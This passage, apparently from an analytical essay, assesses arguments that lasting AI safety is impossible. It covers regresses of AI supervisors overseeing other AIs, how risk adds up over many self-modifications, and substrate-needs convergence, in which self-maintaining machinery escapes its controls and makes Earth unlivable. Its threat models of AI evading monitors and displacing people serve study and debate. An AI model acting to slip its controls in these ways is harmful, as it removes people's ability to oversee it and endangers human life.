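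Gumbau Mezquita also considers using a second AI to supervise the first. He argues that a supervisor able to audit everything a general AI does must itself be a general AI. If it modifies itself, nobody can certify in general that it will keep supervising correctly. A third AI could watch the second, but the AI at the top would always be uncertified. He thinks this undermines proposals for overseeing powerful AI with other AIs, such as having two of them debate in front of a judge.

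The argument depends on the supervisor modifying itself, which its designers could prevent by freezing it. The supervisor also needn't be as capable as the AI it supervises, since a 300-line program can check a proof that only a superintelligence could have found. Gumbau Mezquita says a weaker supervisor would always have a blind spot, but his proof covers only supervisors that watch behavior on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that reads code and checks proofs can cover infinitely many inputs, as the induction for the mail program does.

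His regress is a much better objection to supervisors that rely on judgement. No short proof is available to settle whether a new version might manipulate factory workers, and a frozen supervisor may soon not be capable enough to judge. The developers would then want to upgrade the supervisor, and they would need some reason to trust the upgrade.

### When many small risks add up to a small one

Proofs leave some risk at each change, because the assumptions behind them may be false. Let r_t be the chance that change number t causes the harm, given that no earlier change did. The chance that the harm never happens is

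(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

If every r_t is below 1, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

is finite. Both halves of the proof are short:

1. Suppose the sum is infinite. Since 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), the chance of getting through the first n changes is at most e^−(r₁ + … + r_n). That shrinks to zero as n grows.
2. Suppose the sum is finite. Beyond some point, the remaining risks must add up to less than 50%. The chance of harm after that point can't exceed their sum, so the AI has at least an even chance of getting through all the remaining changes. It also has some chance of reaching that point, because no single risk is 100%.

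For example, suppose the risk is 0.5% at the first change and halves with each later change. The infinite sum 0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … is 1%, so the total risk stays under 1% however many changes the AI makes.

| Risk at change t | Total after 10 changes | After 1 million | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, halving each time | 1.0% | 1.0% | just under 1% |
| 0.5% divided by t² | 0.77% | 0.82% | 0.82% |
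| 0.5% divided by t | 1.5% | 6.9% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the risk falls toward zero, but so slowly that harm is eventually certain. Yet the total risk would take about 10^60 changes to reach even 50%. We can therefore infer very little about the next thousand years from an argument that disaster is certain "eventually" unless the argument includes a rate.

A claim with an end date only has to cover a finite number of changes, but it can still be extremely hard to establish. To keep the total risk under 1% over a billion equally risky changes, each change could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 100 billion. Testing can't show a risk that low, because evaluators would need about 300 billion trials without a failure for every change.

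### What would make the risk fall

The halving example describes a fairly ordinary kind of doubt. Suppose all the changes depend on one method of proof, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. Every change is safe if the method is sound, but each has a 50% chance of causing the harm if it is flawed. The risk at the first change is then 0.5%. If that change causes no harm, the method is less likely to be flawed, so the risk falls to about 0.25% at the next change, then about 0.125%, and so on. The total can never exceed 1%, because the harm can happen only if the method is flawed.

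Yudkowsky gives much the same reason for wanting something like proof here. He argues that if each of a billion changes carries its own independent risk, a failure is almost certain, so designers need a method that doesn't add a new chance of failure with each change. A critic replied that statistical methods could also link the failures together. That may be so, but with either approach, the total risk stays low because the failures are linked.

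A safety claim can stop holding when the AI is used in new conditions. An AI that kept entering new industries would keep meeting conditions its designers hadn't assumed, as Ariane 4's software did when it was reused on Ariane 5. A good record in the old industries would be only weak evidence of safety in the new ones.

Risk might also fall because each version is better at checking the next. If each version missed half the share of dangerous mistakes that its parent missed, the risk would halve with each change. But the successors would also be more complicated. If each one contained twice as many dangerous mistakes as the last, the risk from each change would stay constant, and over enough changes harm would become almost certain.

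Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that, with enough investment, people could build AI-run institutions that would very probably pursue a fixed set of values until something external stopped them. It argues that such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. The paper mainly claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely. If the institution's values included keeping the Earth habitable, it would satisfy even Landry's definition of safety for far longer than a thousand years.

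### How machinery might come to displace people

Landry and Ellen think the risk from self-sustaining machinery would not fall. Their theory is substrate-needs convergence, which holds that such machinery will gradually change the Earth to suit machines and so end human life. "Substrate" here means the physical material that something is made of. In outline the argument runs as follows:

1. *The machinery maintains itself.* Parts wear out, so it has to run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that make new ones, without people.
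2. *The parts vary.* Manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, the machines learn new code, and engineers' old designs connect up in new ways. Some of the effects are ones that no controller foresaw.
3. *Selection acts on the variation.* Parts and code whose effects help to preserve or copy them become more common. Nothing has to intend this, just as no bacterium intends to resist antibiotics.
4. *Control can't hold selection back.* The machinery can detect and correct only a small share of its own effects, while selection acts on all of them.
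5. *Machines need different conditions from people.* Making a silicon chip involves melting silicon at about 1,400 °C, for example, and a body can't stray far from room temperature.
6. *The Earth changes to suit the machines.* At some point it leaves the range in which people can live.

Substrate-needs convergence reaches a much stronger conclusion than uncontainability, which concerns only what people can show. If the theory is right, the weak safety claim is false, because the chance of extinction approaches 100%. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, says that a self-sufficient machine system compatible with biological life is impossible in principle.

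The clearest account of the argument is Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which breaks it into nine steps. Petillo tries to show that the argument is plausible but takes no position on whether it is true. Petillo thinks most alignment research assumes that a powerful enough AI will get what it wants. If the argument is correct, that assumption is wrong, because an AI could want people to live and still slowly lose the struggle to control its own parts, as a person can die of a cancer that their immune system failed to suppress.

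Ellen argues that even a single centralized AI with no rivals would evolve, because it would store different code in different pieces of hardware, and some pieces would last longer or spread their code further. Ruling out evolution would require assuming that no variant ever gained any advantage. This seems right, but it shows only that selection would happen. Whether selection would outpace the machinery for correcting it depends on how strong the selection was and how well the machinery worked.

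Suppose a harmful variant makes 3% more copies of itself in each generation, and checks remove 3% of the copies. Its numbers then change by a factor of 1.03 × 0.97, or about 0.999, so it slowly dies out. Ellen's best reply is that checks also select for variants they can't detect, and an undetected variant with the same advantage would double in number about every 23 generations. A variant would be easier to detect while it was making a planet uninhabitable, but by then it might be too common to remove.

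### The comparison with perpetual motion

Ellen thinks people who want to keep self-sustaining AI safe may be making the same kind of mistake as inventors who tried to build perpetual motion machines. A perpetual motion machine stops because it loses energy to its surroundings. A learning machine would keep running, but contact with the world would keep altering it, and it would gradually lose its tendency to run as its designers intended.

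The comparison with perpetual motion is a useful warning that decades of effort don't show that a problem has a solution, but it is a weak argument that lasting AI safety is impossible. Perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved, which physicists have confirmed in many experiments. Nobody has found a comparable law for safety. Physics also allows a machine to run for a very long time if it has a source of energy, and an AI could spend energy on correcting its errors. A refrigerator keeps food cold as long as someone keeps it plugged in and repaired. Ellen accepts that lasting AI safety could be very hard rather than impossible, as flight once was.

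### Porter's objections

Mitchell Porter, who debated the theory with Ellen on LessWrong, thinks it deserves attention as an ecological view of AI but doubts that its conclusion is inevitable. He suggested that the machines might leave Earth. Ellen replied that they would have no way to decide this collectively. Moving into space would take resources, so selection would favor the machines that stayed.

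That answer assumes nobody coordinates the machines. If a dominant AI could make nearly all of them leave and stop the rest from spreading, what the machines lose by leaving wouldn't settle the question. The answer would then depend on whether the coordination could last.

Porter argued that it could, and gave the example of cattle in India. Cows would be a convenient source of meat, yet the Hindu majority has never accepted eating them. A machine civilization might have a similar custom of leaving the Earth alone. Ellen had several answers:

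- Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is very short in evolutionary terms.
- Cows and people are both mammals, need similar conditions and benefit from each other.
- Some people in India do slaughter or export cows, whereas the machines' restraint would have to be almost universal.

The point about time is awkward for Ellen, whose essay expects machine evolution to cause human extinction within hundreds of years. A custom that lasted 4,000 years would be more than enough to refute that. But generations are probably a fairer measure than years. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, and machines that could reproduce their parts in a month would go through 160 generations in just over 13 years.

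The demand for almost universal restraint is more serious. A custom of not eating beef can survive a few people who break it, but restraint among machines might not survive a few that began to multiply without limit. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues for an extreme version of this demand, in which any barrier between machines and living things would have to be perfect forever, because a single momentary pinhole would let through machines that went on to consume everything. But the barrier doesn't have to be certain to hold forever. As the halving example shows, the chance of a pinhole ever appearing could be under 1%. The argument also assumes that nothing could catch the escaped machines while they were still few.

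Porter suggested many layers of protection that would all have to fail at once. Five independent safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, would all fail in the same year about once in 10 billion years. Ellen answered that redundancy works for aircraft, whose software is fairly stable, but not for an AI that keeps learning to do things its safeguards weren't designed for. In effect, she was claiming that the safeguards would share weaknesses. If a new development defeated all five once in 100,000 years on average, the risk of this happening within a thousand years would be about 1%, instead of 1 in 10 million.

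Porter's most general objection is that these are at best arguments that safety is unachievable in practice, not that it is logically impossible. Ellen replied that if safety is unachievable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is a fair point about policy, but it gives up the claim that safety is impossible in principle, and a practical argument needs evidence about how large the risk is.

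### The premises that nobody has tested

The argument depends on the premise that control can't keep up with selection. Ellen agrees that this is the main point in dispute, and Petillo writes that proving it is beyond the essay's scope. In the LessWrong discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a reader asked for a link to the proof. Ellen didn't give one, and said that conveying the argument took long conversations with people willing to put in the time.

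Another reader there thought small errors needn't build up, because engineers can add backups that cancel them, and a superintelligence should be better at this than people. A defender of the theory pointed to the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. The incident shows that careful organizations miss things, but commercial flying is still extremely safe, so it is a poor example of errors building up until the whole system fails.

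Petillo asks whether the world behaves more like a gas, in which the random movements of molecules average out, or like three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny errors grow until prediction is hopeless. Presumably some parts of the world behave like the gas and others like the orbiting bodies, but the theory holds only if the parts that matter for survival behave like the orbiting bodies.

It is also unclear whether control gets harder as a system gains parts. Elephants have many times more cells than people, but they seem to die of cancer less often. Ellen would say that evolution favors an elephant's defenses against cancer because they help the elephant survive, while defenses that protect people would only be a burden to machines. That is a good reason not to expect such defenses to arise by themselves, but it doesn't show that machines built to maintain them would fail.

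| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Machinery will maintain itself without people | None exists yet, so this is a forecast |
| Its parts and code will vary | Strong, since all manufacturing and learning produce variation |
| Selection will favor variants that preserve or copy themselves | Strong as a general principle, but nobody has measured its strength in such machinery |
| No system could control this selection | No proof or direct test |
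| Machines' needs will make the Earth unlivable | Weak: factories melt silicon today in towns where people live |
| This will take at most hundreds of years | No calculation based on rates of selection |

Ellen expects the conflict to come from countless conditions besides temperature. That makes the premise about machines' needs harder to test and to refute.

Ellen's argument about timing relies partly on the growth of energy use. Ellen writes that if the trend of the past thousand years continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. Such growth would be disastrous whoever caused it, but the calculation extrapolates a trend and doesn't involve selection among machines. Ellen admits that working out actual rates is beyond the essay. Sandberg and Landry had planned to go through some of the reasoning at a workshop but got distracted by other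 discussions.

Researchers could study the premise about control without building self-sustaining machinery. They could let self-copying programs compete for computer time while a monitor tried to remove the ones that spread at the others' expense. If the monitor fell further behind as the population grew, even when its resources grew in proportion, that would be evidence for Landry and Ellen. If the monitor kept up, their supporters would have to explain why control would still fail on the scale of a planet.
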